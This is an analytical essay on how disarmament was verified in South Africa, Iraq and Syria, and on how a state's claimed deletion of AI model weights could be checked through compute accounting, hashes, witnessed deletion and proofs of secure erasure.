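When the South African government stopped making nuclear weapons in November 1989, it had six bombs and parts of a seventh. The bombs used highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, compared with 0.7 per cent for natural uranium. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered staff to dismantle the bombs. Armscor, the state arms company in charge of them, removed the uranium, melted it down, and by September 1991 had returned all of it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had produced it. South Africa had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that July, and in October it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material. Olli Heinonen points out in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that the list did not mention the weapons programme.

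De Klerk revealed the programme to parliament on 24 March 1993. A week earlier he had ordered staff to destroy the weapons documents, and they finished the day before his speech. No foreign inspector had watched any of this. The government had appointed a South African physicist, Wynand Mouton, as an independent auditor. But Kelley (2020), who had been the only IAEA employee with clearance to examine the bomb designs, writes in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* that Mouton largely confined himself to the return of the uranium.

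South Africa had also misled inspectors. In 1992 the IAEA asked to visit Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert. Its hosts there described a large metal building as a store and workshop. The team reported no evidence that anyone had tested nuclear devices there. That was literally true, but South Africa had dug two shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s for underground tests, which it acknowledged only in 1993.

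The inspectors already had suspicions, because South Africa had declared far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could explain. Demetrius Perricos, who led the team that checked the weapons, recalled in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recorded conversations from the American government laboratory PNNL, that the IAEA would soon have had to raise the matter itself. South Africa had hidden the uranium's purpose but declared how much it had, whereas Iraq had hidden the quantities, which inspectors most needed to know.

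### The uranium balance

Perricos and two colleagues later published an account of the work in the IAEA's Bulletin: von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), in *Nuclear verification in South Africa*. The inspectors' hardest task was to establish that South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had ever made, and they began with a material balance. An enrichment plant splits uranium into a small enriched product and a much larger quantity of depleted uranium, called tails. It neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so what goes in must equal what comes out:

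*F* × *f* = *P* × *p* + *T* × *t* + losses

*F*, *P* and *T* are the weights of the feed, product and tails, and *f*, *p* and *t* are the fractions of each that are uranium-235. If inspectors know everything except the product, they can calculate how much uranium-235 it should contain and compare that amount with the declaration.

A small error in measuring the tails can cause a large error in the estimate of how much uranium-235 went into the product. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, containing about 710 kilograms of uranium-235, and nearly all of the uranium leaves as tails. If the tails are 0.45 per cent uranium-235, they hold about 450 kilograms of it, which leaves 260 for the product. If they are really 0.40 per cent, they hold about 400 kilograms, which leaves 310. An error of 0.05 percentage points could therefore conceal 50 kilograms, twice the amount from which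 the IAEA assumes a state might be able to make a bomb.

South Africa had measured its valuable enriched uranium well by the standards of the time, but it had no formal programme for controlling its measurements of the tails. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported apparent discrepancies at both enrichment plants, the pilot plant that had made the bomb material and a larger one that made fuel for a power station. The inspector responsible for the enrichment question said of the pilot plant, in another of the PNNL conversations, that "you couldn't do any U235 balance".

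He instead worked out how much highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have made. South Africa gave the team 15 years of operating records, which covered the material going in and out, when each part of the plant was running and, from 1980, the electricity it used. It also provided technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant and introduced the inspectors to scientists who had tried to reduce those losses. The inspector reconstructed the plant's history with a hand calculator and allowed for the losses. He said he did not know South Africa's declared figure until he had given his own estimate.

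That makes the result much more convincing than Iraq's count of anthrax warheads, which Iraq revised after hearing the laboratories' findings. *The Denuclearization of Africa* (IAEA, 1993) concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced. The team had also reduced the discrepancy in the pilot plant's balance to a level that ordinary measurement uncertainty could explain. But consistent figures need not match exactly, and this uncertainty could still have concealed some uranium. The IAEA had given the discrepancy at the larger plant a lower priority and had not yet resolved it.

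Inspectors and South African staff then spent years measuring small quantities of highly enriched uranium in thousands of waste drums. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) estimates that this added a relatively small amount to the declared stock. These corrections did not reopen the case, although in Iraq even small changes in a count had made inspectors suspect that the government was hiding something.

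South Africa had to keep its operating records for only five years, but by luck many survived from as far back as the mid-1970s. The IAEA sent samples to the FBI and agencies in other countries, which tested their age and confirmed the dates. The inspector who used the records said he had never doubted them, because after a while he could recognise the habits of the people who had written them. The operators had written them to run a plant, mostly before anyone planned to give up the bombs, so they had little reason to slant them towards a later claim of disarmament. UNSCOM had no comparable records for Iraq's biological weapons.

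### The dismantled bombs

The IAEA compared Armscor's dismantling data with the Atomic Energy Corporation's records of the highly enriched uranium it had supplied for the weapons, and concluded that all of it had been returned. Neither organisation had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the programme, because they regarded it as ordinary metal of little value. The IAEA saw no sign that a substantial amount was missing and accepted the gap in the records.

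There was much less evidence that the other parts had been destroyed. Armscor's staff had made brief handwritten lists of what they removed from the deliverable bombs, but recorded nothing for the first bomb (a demonstration device) or the experimental models. However, they had kept some of the damaged components and the logbooks of how they built each weapon. Inspectors found that the numbers on these components matched the logbooks and lists. Perricos recalled spending about four days in a vault on this work, with a colleague helping him with the Afrikaans.

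A note from the time, included in NonPro Archive's *South Africa* (2023), reports that South Africa said it had already destroyed all the weapons components, drawings and computer software. If that had been strictly true, the inspectors would have had far less to check. The IAEA asked South Africa to destroy the sensitive parts and drawings that remained, and to keep the archive for another three months in case questions came up.

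The inspectors could also question the people who had done the work. South Africa gave them access "anytime, anyplace", as Perricos put it, except that, according to Kelley, they could not investigate foreign suppliers or the military systems that would have delivered the bombs. Kelley thinks these limits did not generally prevent success.

The access helped the IAEA explain one awkward finding. At a test site near Potchefstroom, where engineers had detonated a device without nuclear material, the IAEA collected a metal fragment and found traces of highly enriched uranium on it. Inspectors questioned the South Africans but tried not to reveal why. The South Africans explained that staff had machined the metal on lathes they had also used for bomb uranium. This fitted the laboratory result, and Kelley considered the matter resolved. Iraq, by contrast, never gave an explanation that UNSCOM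 could accept for the unexpected residues that laboratories found on its warhead fragments.

The IAEA had to rely much more on South Africa's word for the designs. Inspectors could weigh the uranium and match the parts to a particular bomb, but they had no such test for a drawing that someone might have taken home. According to Perricos, after the cross-checking, the team and its hosts filled large trucks with the programme's papers and burned them in the desert. He acknowledged that nobody could guarantee there were no copies.

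### Later criticism

Kelley accepts that South Africa's declaration was complete, but he criticizes how both sides handled the evidence. He calls the destruction of the non-nuclear components "haphazard". Staff put some parts in storage, paid little or no attention to computer codes, and spent little time looking for documents at the Atomic Energy Corporation. He says they also kept the bombs intact, without their uranium, until 1993 so that the government could change its mind.

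The IAEA then lost most of its evidence. It had kept the detailed findings to itself, so no member state had a second copy. By 2004 it could find almost none of the notes and photographs from 1993. Some turned up in 2008, and a file clerk destroyed them the following year. Anyone repeating the check today would have to rely mainly on the published conclusions and the participants' memories, including Kelley's.

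According to the History News Network, the CIA's Nonproliferation Center and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed at the time about whether South Africa's declaration was honest, and one suggestion was that the country had sent some of the material abroad. No evidence of deception has emerged since majority rule. The IAEA revisited the main sites in 2004 but did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

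### Syria's declaration and the finds of 2026

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, in 2013 to avert air strikes after a chemical attack on Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. It declared weapons at 26 locations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty. The OPCW verified the destruction of declared weapons in Syria until 2014, but it could not confirm that the declaration, which Syria amended repeatedly, was accurate or complete. According to AP (2026), the OPCW has said it has reason to believe there are another 100 sites.

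The OPCW also found evidence that President Bashar al-Assad's government had repeatedly used chemical weapons in the civil war, which the government denied. One of the attacks, at Latamneh, took place in 2017, when Syria should have had no chemical weapons left. UNSCOM never had evidence like this about Iraq after 1991, so the case for a hidden stockpile was much stronger in Syria.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Two months later, the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, spoke in Damascus of "eleven years of obstruction", according to Global Issues' *Syria* (2025). The new authorities gave inspectors full access to the sites and people they asked for. Even so, 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised about Syria's chemical weapons declaration remained unresolved in June 2025, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile*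 (2025).

In May 2026, inspectors reached several undeclared sites they considered a high priority and found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. The Syrian delegation reported 54 aerial bombs similar to those used at Latamneh and 25 surface-to-surface munitions similar to those used at Ghouta (Karabacak and Demir, 2026, *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found*). The searchers also found materials for making sarin. Syria detained 18 people, including senior officers and former weapons scientists.

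In June, Britain told the Security Council that the find was further proof of Assad's deception, while Russia questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame, according to UN News' *Syria*. The new government has an interest in blaming the old one, but OPCW inspectors saw the munitions themselves. France thought the discovery had only begun to reveal the hidden programme.

In July the OPCW restored to Syria the rights it had suspended in 2021, as Al-Monitor's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria* (2026) reported. In August it verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. By late November Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, and inspectors had identified what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث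 برنامج الأسد* (2026). Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (2026), a report from Syria's state news agency, announced the destruction of a first chemical missile on 26 November, again under OPCW verification.

The main find in Syria came almost a year and a half after Assad fell. After the first year of open access, an observer might have concluded that there was nothing to find. A new government can give full access and still not know where its predecessor hid things.

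### The three cases together

| | Iraq | South Africa | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside witnesses | None to the secret destruction | None; a domestic auditor for the uranium | OPCW inspectors, for declared weapons |
| Surviving records | Many on production, very few on destruction | 15 years of plant records and the bombs' logbooks | More than 100,000 pages, released after Assad fell |
| Measurable material | Missile and warhead fragments, but little use for melted casings or dumped agent | The uranium itself, and numbered parts | Declared weapons, then the munitions found in 2026 |
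| Earlier deception | Years of false declarations | About 18 months of silence about the bombs | An incomplete declaration and denial of attacks |
| Access | Broad rights, often obstructed | Any site, with two agreed limits on questions | Obstructed under Assad, full afterwards |
| Incentive to disclose | Weak, because Iraq doubted that sanctions would end | Strong, with apartheid about to end | Weak for Assad, strong for his successors |
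| Result | Not accepted; no stockpile found later | Accepted in 1993 | Not accepted; hidden weapons found later |

South Africa's experience suggests that a state can destroy weapons without witnesses and still be believed. But South Africa never had to prove that its most important material was gone, because it had kept the uranium and inspectors could weigh it. Iraq had poured its anthrax and VX onto the ground. Iraq's closest equivalent to the uranium was the set of missile engines that UNSCOM dug up and identified, and Iraq was also fairly successful in accounting for those.

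Syria shows that supervision is not enough either if the declaration is incomplete. Together, the cases suggest that Iraq's worst mistakes were concealing its original quantities of weapons and continuing to lie about them. They also suggest that the secret destruction did so much harm because it removed the best means of correcting those lies.

Three cases cannot establish this, however, partly because the weapons differed. Making enough enriched uranium for a bomb takes a large plant, which generates years of paperwork, whereas a small team can grow anthrax in ordinary equipment. If South Africa had built biological weapons and poured them away, inspectors might have had much less to measure, even if the government had been just as open.

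South Africa's cooperation also came with a change of political course. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a study of how the country responded to foreign pressure, accepts the usual view that the end of apartheid was the immediate cause of its disarmament. It also says the country's leaders had earlier refused to sign the treaty because they did not expect signing to spare them punishment, much as Iraq's leaders later doubted that disclosure would end the sanctions. By 1993 de Klerk's government expected to hand over power and wanted to leave a clear record. It had both good evidence and strong reasons to share it with the IAEA, so the case doesn't show how far the evidence would have persuaded inspectors without the change of course.

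The inspector who made the blind estimate of uranium production said his team would have had no chance without South Africa's cooperation, especially its help in understanding the plant's chemical losses. Even the evidence that seems least dependent on goodwill therefore relied on it, by his account. In Syria, too, the decisive access and documents came from a new government. None of the three cases shows whether a government that had lied for years and meant to stay in power could have won acceptance by producing good records.

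## What evidence an unrecorded deletion of model weights would leave

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A government that gave up a model would have to delete every copy. If it did so alone and kept no records, inspectors would have to judge its claim from the kinds of evidence UNSCOM used in Iraq: stock accounts, physical remains, documents and witnesses. They could also look for signs that someone was still running the model.

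The case is hypothetical. As of late 2026, no agreement in force seems to require a state to delete model weights, and no state seems to have said it deleted any.

### Rules and proposals in late 2026

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the two sides wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and open a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of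 military SI*. President Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

American companies have also made promises, but none about deletion. In September 2026 the heads of six of them signed a White House accord. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists its four layers of safeguards: internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that screens foreign investment argued that the accord does not legally compel the companies to do anything, because it states only what they "believe" they "should" do.

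In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not tell its users apart by nationality, so it took both models offline, according to Japan Today's *U.S. order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism*. A company that takes a model offline can keep the weights and switch the model back on later, which it could not do after deleting them.

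Treaty proposals have focused on training. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed a ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, suggested a threshold above which development would need oversight. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a 15-article treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). None of its articles requires a state to delete weights.

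### Why a limit on training might require deletion

A limit on training does not remove existing models. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit by mid-2025. The draft lets people keep using them and bans only large amounts of further training. One reason is that developers have published the weights of many of these models, so no government could recover every copy. The other is that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much towards creating superintelligence just by running.

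The second reason weakens as models improve. Scher and colleagues say that the world needs to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system. If a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, a treaty would have to control how people used it as well as how they trained new ones, which they expect to be more invasive and much harder to verify. Governments that reached an agreement too late could either watch every large group of chips that might run such a model or require the model's owners to delete it, and deletion would look simpler. A state that had stayed below the limit might also insist on deletion to keep its rival from holding a permanent lead.

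Older arms treaties required states to give up weapons they already had. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of capital ships, as a precedent for setting a limit below the current maximum. It supports a stronger rule than the one in their draft, since the treaty listed by name the ships to be scrapped. Unlike a scrapped battleship, though, deleted model weights may still exist as a copy elsewhere.

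The draft is much stricter about hardware than about weights. A state may not destroy AI chips without oversight, and a broken chip counts as a working one until the treaty's technical body has arranged to certify its destruction. If a later treaty required deletion but had no such rule for weights, a state could delete them without a record, as Iraq did with weapons in 1991, and break no procedure.

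### Counting the training runs

UNSCOM used the capacity of Iraq's fermenters to estimate how much anthrax Iraq could have made. Inspectors could similarly estimate how many large models a state could have trained, because training takes a measurable amount of time on specialised chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. Under this method, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, lets others check it, and then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run.

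A rough calculation suggests that the register would have to be nearly complete. Scher and colleagues assume that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, runs at half its theoretical speed in training, or about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A state with 10,000 of them could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, enough to train 31 models that each require 10²⁵ operations. If inspectors verified that 90 per cent of the chip time had gone on other work, the rest would be enough to train three. To rule out even one, they would have to account for about 97 per cent.

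The IAEA had a similar problem with South Africa's enrichment plants and dealt with it partly by using operating records going back to the mid-1970s. A state that began its register only after signing an agreement would have no comparable records for earlier years. Inspectors would have to reconstruct those years from chip sales, electricity use and technicians' memories.

Inspectors would also need to know that they had found all the chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The uncertainty about 1,000 chips matters because a hidden site of that size could train a model using 10²⁵ operations in about four months. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, limit their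 analysis to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and warn that developers have yet to build or test much of the technology for checking even those.

Compute accounting also counts training runs, and one run can produce several models. Developers save intermediate versions and can turn the final one into many variants with a little more training. A state might also have bought, stolen or downloaded weights without using its own chip time. UNSCOM had suppliers' records for Iraq's missiles, but inspectors might have none for weights acquired this way. The victim of a theft, for example, still has the originals and may not know that they were copied.

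Even with these gaps, inspectors would probably have a better baseline for large models than UNSCOM had for biological weapons. They could say with some confidence that a state had trained no more than a certain number of large models, but accounting for the copies would be harder.

### Counting the copies

A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a single drive. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so a connection that carries a billion bits per second can transfer the model in about four and a half hours.

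| Number of weights | Size at two bytes each | Transfer at 1 gigabit per second | H100 chips needed to hold it in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 200 gigabytes | 27 minutes | 3 |
| 1 trillion | 2 terabytes | 4 hours 27 minutes | 25 |
| 5 trillion | 10 terabytes | 22 hours | 125 |

A material balance works for missiles because a state cannot turn one missile into two and firing a missile uses it up. The number of copies of a model's weights left also equals the number made minus the number deleted, but a state can make another copy in a few hours with almost no material, and running the model does not use up a copy. Watching a state delete 40 copies would not show inspectors whether it had another.

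Accounting for every AI chip would not show whether copies of the weights remain, because copying a file needs no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep weights from leaving a data centre. This could make a count of copies meaningful, but only if the security was in place when the model was trained, because security added later cannot rule out earlier copies.

Sudden inspections would help less than they did in Iraq. Under the draft treaty, a state must let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it. Officials may search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime, which would help stop anyone removing chips by lorry. But the trillion-weight model in the example could be sent over the connection described there in less than a fifth of that time.

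Copying also makes honest mistakes more likely. Large organisations back up their files automatically, and engineers make working copies for tests. A government could order every copy deleted and wrongly believe its staff had done so, much as Iraq lost track of some of its old chemical shells. A forgotten backup would be in much better condition than those shells, and inspectors who found one would struggle to tell it from a copy the state had hidden.

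### Wiped and shredded drives

Overwriting a drive erases its old contents but leaves the drive intact. An inspector who reads the whole drive will find only zeros or random numbers, which look the same whether they replaced an AI model or payroll records. Some drives keep a running total of the data written to them. If that total is at least 2 terabytes, the drive could have held the model, but many ordinary drives also reach that total.

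A shredded drive would provide even less evidence. Inspectors might match a serial number among the pieces to a purchase record and establish that the state had owned the drive. But the pieces, like Iraq's ingots, would show only that something had been destroyed, not what it was. Even a cryptographic proof that a state had erased a particular device would apply only to that device.

A carelessly erased drive would be better evidence. If inspectors knew the model's weights, they might match surviving stretches of numbers to them, much as UNSCOM matched fragments to a known warhead design. The match would show that a copy had once been there and that someone had damaged it. UNSCOM could subtract a warhead identified this way from the total, but inspectors looking for weights would have no total number of copies to subtract from.

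The state and inspectors would also dispute where such tests could be done. The draft treaty forbids inspectors to take storage devices or data away from a training site, because these might contain trade secrets or the model itself. A state guarding a valuable model would have a stronger reason to refuse tests abroad than Iraq had when it withheld its engine fragments.

Searching the country without finding a retained copy would provide little evidence that none existed, because inspectors could miss a single drive as easily as a vial of bacteria.

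### Logs and witnesses

Data centres commonly log who opened a file, who moved it and when. Such logs could be the best evidence, because computers produce them automatically to run and protect the system. South Africa's plant records were convincing for much the same reason. A complete log might show every transfer of the weights from the end of training to the deletion of the last copy.

The people who control a system may be able to alter its logs. Inspectors would put more trust in records held by someone else, such as a foreign cloud company or a network operator, as UNSCOM did when it relied on the missile supplier's engine numbers. Outside records might reveal a large transfer that the state had not mentioned, but they could not show a copy that someone made inside the building and carried out.

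A modern data centre would have no logs only if it had switched off logging or erased them, so missing logs would be more suspicious than Iraq's missing paperwork. They would be much less suspicious if the operator normally discarded logs after a few months and the inspectors arrived a year later.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how useful witnesses would be. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective for a wide range of claims. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

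Training a frontier model involves hundreds of people, but secretly keeping a copy of its weights may involve only a handful, so inspectors have a better chance of hearing about a secret training run than about a secret copy. Suppose that each person who knows of a violation has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is more than 99 per cent if 500 people know, but about 3 per cent if three know. These estimates are too high if officials coach witnesses, as Iraq's did, because the witnesses' decisions are then not independent.

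Staff could still help establish the baseline by saying which models existed, how large they were and where the organisation stored them. But their sincere belief that all the weights were gone would be no more conclusive than Hussein Kamel's belief about Iraq's weapons.

The draft treaty offers whistleblowers protection and asylum, which UNSCOM could not promise Iraqi scientists on the same scale. But the draft also lets a researcher's home government oversee interviews to prevent improper behavior. Blix had asked for private interviews in Iraq to avoid this kind of supervision.

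### Recognising a model from its outputs

Models differ in their choice of words, their mistakes and their answers to unusual questions. Researchers have developed methods that use these differences to judge which model wrote a text. Inspectors could collect answers from a model before its deletion, later put the same questions to a service suspected of running it, and compare the two sets statistically. The Iraqi case has no equivalent, because a hidden missile produces nothing to detect until someone fires it.

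How strongly a match suggests that a model was retained depends on the test's error rates and on how rare retained models are. Suppose inspectors test 1,000 services, one of which secretly runs the supposedly deleted model, and the test recognises that model 95 per cent of the time. The chance that a match is correct then depends heavily on how often the test wrongly flags other models.

| Different models wrongly flagged | Expected false alarms | Chance that a flagged service really runs the deleted model |
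|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

These figures are illustrative, but they show why a test that sounds accurate could produce mostly false accusations. Picking the most likely author from five known models is also easier than determining whether an unknown model is the deleted one. Asking more questions would reduce chance errors, but the test could still confuse related models. Developers often train new models on the outputs of older ones or build several from the same weights, and the resulting models may share the traits the test relies on.

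A treaty would have to specify whether a smaller model trained on a deleted model's answers counts as a retained copy. A state that keeps the smaller model has kept something of value, but it can still truthfully say that it deleted the larger model's weights.

The test needs genuine samples from the original model. Inspectors could easily collect these from a public model, but the state would have to provide them for a secret one. Inspectors would then be working with material that the other side had selected, as Ekéus was at the chicken farm.

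Like UNSCOM's aerial photographs, the method is better at disproving a claim of deletion than at confirming one. Failing to find a match does not rule out a copy that nobody is running. Even a certain match would not show who had kept the copy, since someone might have stolen the weights before the deletion.

### Where the comparison with Iraq fails

Weights are less worrying than Iraq's weapons in one respect, because a copy on a drive does nothing until someone runs it. The trillion-weight model discussed earlier needs at least 25 H100s just to hold it in memory. The draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total and cost about $500,000 in 2025. An owner could shrink the model to fit by storing each weight less precisely, which usually makes it somewhat worse, but serving thousands of users or running thousands of copies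 at once would take far more chips.

Scott Ritter's test for Iraq was whether it still had a militarily meaningful capability. That test suits model weights better than it suited anthrax, because a state that has kept a model but has few unmonitored chips can do rather little with it. The test doesn't suit harms that a single copy could do. The US government acted against Fable 5 after a report that users could get round its safeguards and use it for cyberattacks, and one successful attack might not need a large data centre.

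Weights do not decay, but they can become obsolete. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years developers could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about 4 × 10²³, which is below the draft treaty's limit. A secret copy would by then have lost most of its advantage.

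This reassurance holds only while progress continues, and the draft treaty would ban the research that drives it. If the ban worked, a model kept from before the agreement might remain the best in the world for decades. A treaty that stopped progress and required deletion would therefore make cheating more rewarding than it would be if newer models kept replacing old ones, and the difference would grow the longer the treaty lasted. Inspectors could not count on questions about old models becoming less important with time, as Aziz argued questions about Iraq's biological agents had.

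Deleting a model's weights also sets a state back less than destroying its missiles does. Staff who still have the training data, the code and the experience can train the model again, and they will probably do it better the second time. With 10,000 unmonitored H100s, they could replace a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days. Iraq also kept its production documents when it blew up its weapons, but it needed factories, imported parts and test flights to rebuild its missiles.

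## How a state could make a deletion claim checkable

A state that wants others to believe it has deleted a model has to start preserving evidence before it deletes anything. Iraq had inventories of its weapons in April 1991, but by the end of that year it had thrown away most of the evidence that could have supported its claim to have destroyed them.

No procedure can prove that every copy is gone. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls it "prohibitively difficult" to verify that a state has deleted every copy of a dangerous model, even if it has. But a state can reduce the doubt a good deal, and most of the steps take little effort if done in the right order.

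### Before deletion

UNSCOM could not trust Iraq's first declaration as a baseline. A state giving up a model would begin by listing every version of it and every place that has held the weights, including backup systems, rented cloud storage, test machines and contractors' offices. The list should include places from which staff have already removed the weights, because inspectors will want to examine those too. Barnett notes that ordinary training leaves many copies, so the list will probably be long. Iraq had fifteen days to declare its weapons. A large organisation would need longer to search for forgotten backups, and it would also need a period in which it could correct the list without penalty.

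The state would then give an outside body a cryptographic hash of each set of weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, often 256 bits long, and changing a single bit of the file produces a different number. In practice, nobody can reconstruct the file from the number or create a second file with the same number.

The deposit commits the state to a particular file without revealing what is in it. A state that has deposited a hash can't quietly substitute another file later, whereas Iraq revised its count of anthrax warheads after hearing the laboratories' results. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from Barnett's institute, Cankaya suggests requiring developers to also deposit hashes of the intermediate versions they save during training. If developers did this routinely, there would be a hash even for a model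 that a state later deleted in secret.

A hash does not show that the file is the model. A state could hash two terabytes of random numbers, destroy them in front of inspectors and keep the weights. To rule this out, inspectors would have to connect the file to the model that people had been using. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), a checker who knows certain details of the original computation can reproduce a model's output to the last bit. These details include the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests the chips were handling together. Inspectors could pick old answers from the logs and use the declared file to reproduce them in a sealed facility. An exact match on enough answers would be strong evidence that the file is the model, provided the logs date from before anyone had a reason to fake them.

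A hash also cannot identify an altered copy. If someone changes one weight in a trillion before hiding a copy, the copy will have a different hash but behave almost exactly as before. The hash therefore identifies only what inspectors saw destroyed. To recognise a hidden copy in use, they would need a collection of the model's answers, which they should gather at this stage, while the model still runs.

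Finally, the state should stop its computers from discarding old logs, and keep records of which training runs took place, when, and on which chips. Iraq destroyed many of its records along with its weapons, but a state can delete weights and keep these records, much as South Africa's plant records still existed after its bombs were gone. It can also deposit hashes of the logs, so that it can't edit them later without detection, and hand over the logs themselves only if a question arises. Two separate bodies should hold the deposits, because the IAEA lost most of its evidence about South Africa and nobody else had a copy.

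### Witnessed deletion

UNSCOM could vouch for the 48 missiles that Iraq destroyed under supervision, but it was still digging up engine parts from the other 85 six years later. A supervised deletion of weights might go as follows:

1. Staff bring the declared drives to a room with no network connection, and inspectors record the serial numbers.
2. Equipment in the room reads each file and calculates its hash, which the inspectors compare with the deposited one.
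3. Staff overwrite the drives and shred them while the inspectors watch.
4. Both sides sign a record of what they saw and deposit it with the hashes.

Hashing a two-terabyte model takes about 33 minutes at a reading speed of one gigabyte a second, so hashing even dozens of copies would not take long.

The hard part is deciding whose computer does the hashing. One supplied by the state could display the expected number whatever was on the drive, and one supplied by the inspectors could secretly record the weights. Cankaya advises that each side use its own computer rather than try to build one that both trust. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried to build trusted computers for three decades, and have failed with anything more complicated than extremely simple chips. Glass fibre splitters, simple enough for both sides to check under a microscope, would send the same data to both computers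 and let each side see all the data leaving the other's computer.

Cankaya designed this arrangement for monitoring working data centres, but it would also suit a deletion room. The staff there could also shred the inspectors' device at the end, which would remove most of the opportunity for theft.

Someone also has to guard the drives from the time the state declares them until they are shredded. Seals and cameras could prevent staff from diverting the drives, as Iraqis diverted missile equipment in 1991, but they could not prevent copies made before the inspectors applied the seals.

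### Proofs of secure erasure

Drives are cheap enough to shred, but a state will want to keep its AI servers, which may also have held the weights. A proof of secure erasure can show that such a machine contains nothing except data the inspectors chose. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, divide the procedure into three phases:

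1. The inspectors' computer sends the machine enough random data to fill its memory, or a short random number from which the machine must calculate that data. Random data can't be compressed, so it leaves no room for anything else.
2. The inspectors' computer asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and times each answer.
3. The inspectors accept the proof only if every answer is correct and arrived within the time limit.

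The time limit stops the machine from discarding some of the random data and then fetching or recalculating it when asked. Designers of earlier versions generally assumed that the machine could get no outside help, which meant jamming its signals or putting it in a metal cage. Bursuc and colleagues proved that it is enough for any helper to be too far away to reply in time.

In a simplified calculation, if a fraction *f* of the machine's memory is held back, each question has a chance *f* of landing on missing data, so the machine passes *r* questions with probability (1 − *f*)^*r*. Hiding a two-terabyte model on a server with 15 terabytes of storage would mean holding back 13 per cent, and the server would have less than one chance in a thousand of passing 50 questions.

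Spreading the model over 134 such servers, with about 15 gigabytes hidden on each, would not help the state, because every server has to pass. With about 52 questions to each server, the chance that all of them would pass is again less than one in a thousand.

Researchers developed memory-erasure protocols to clear malicious software from cheap household and industrial devices. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reports the first direct comparison, of seven protocols on three small controllers. The protocols worked, though they could take several seconds on slow devices. But the largest controller had 440 kilobytes of memory, and a two-terabyte model is about 4.5 million times that size.

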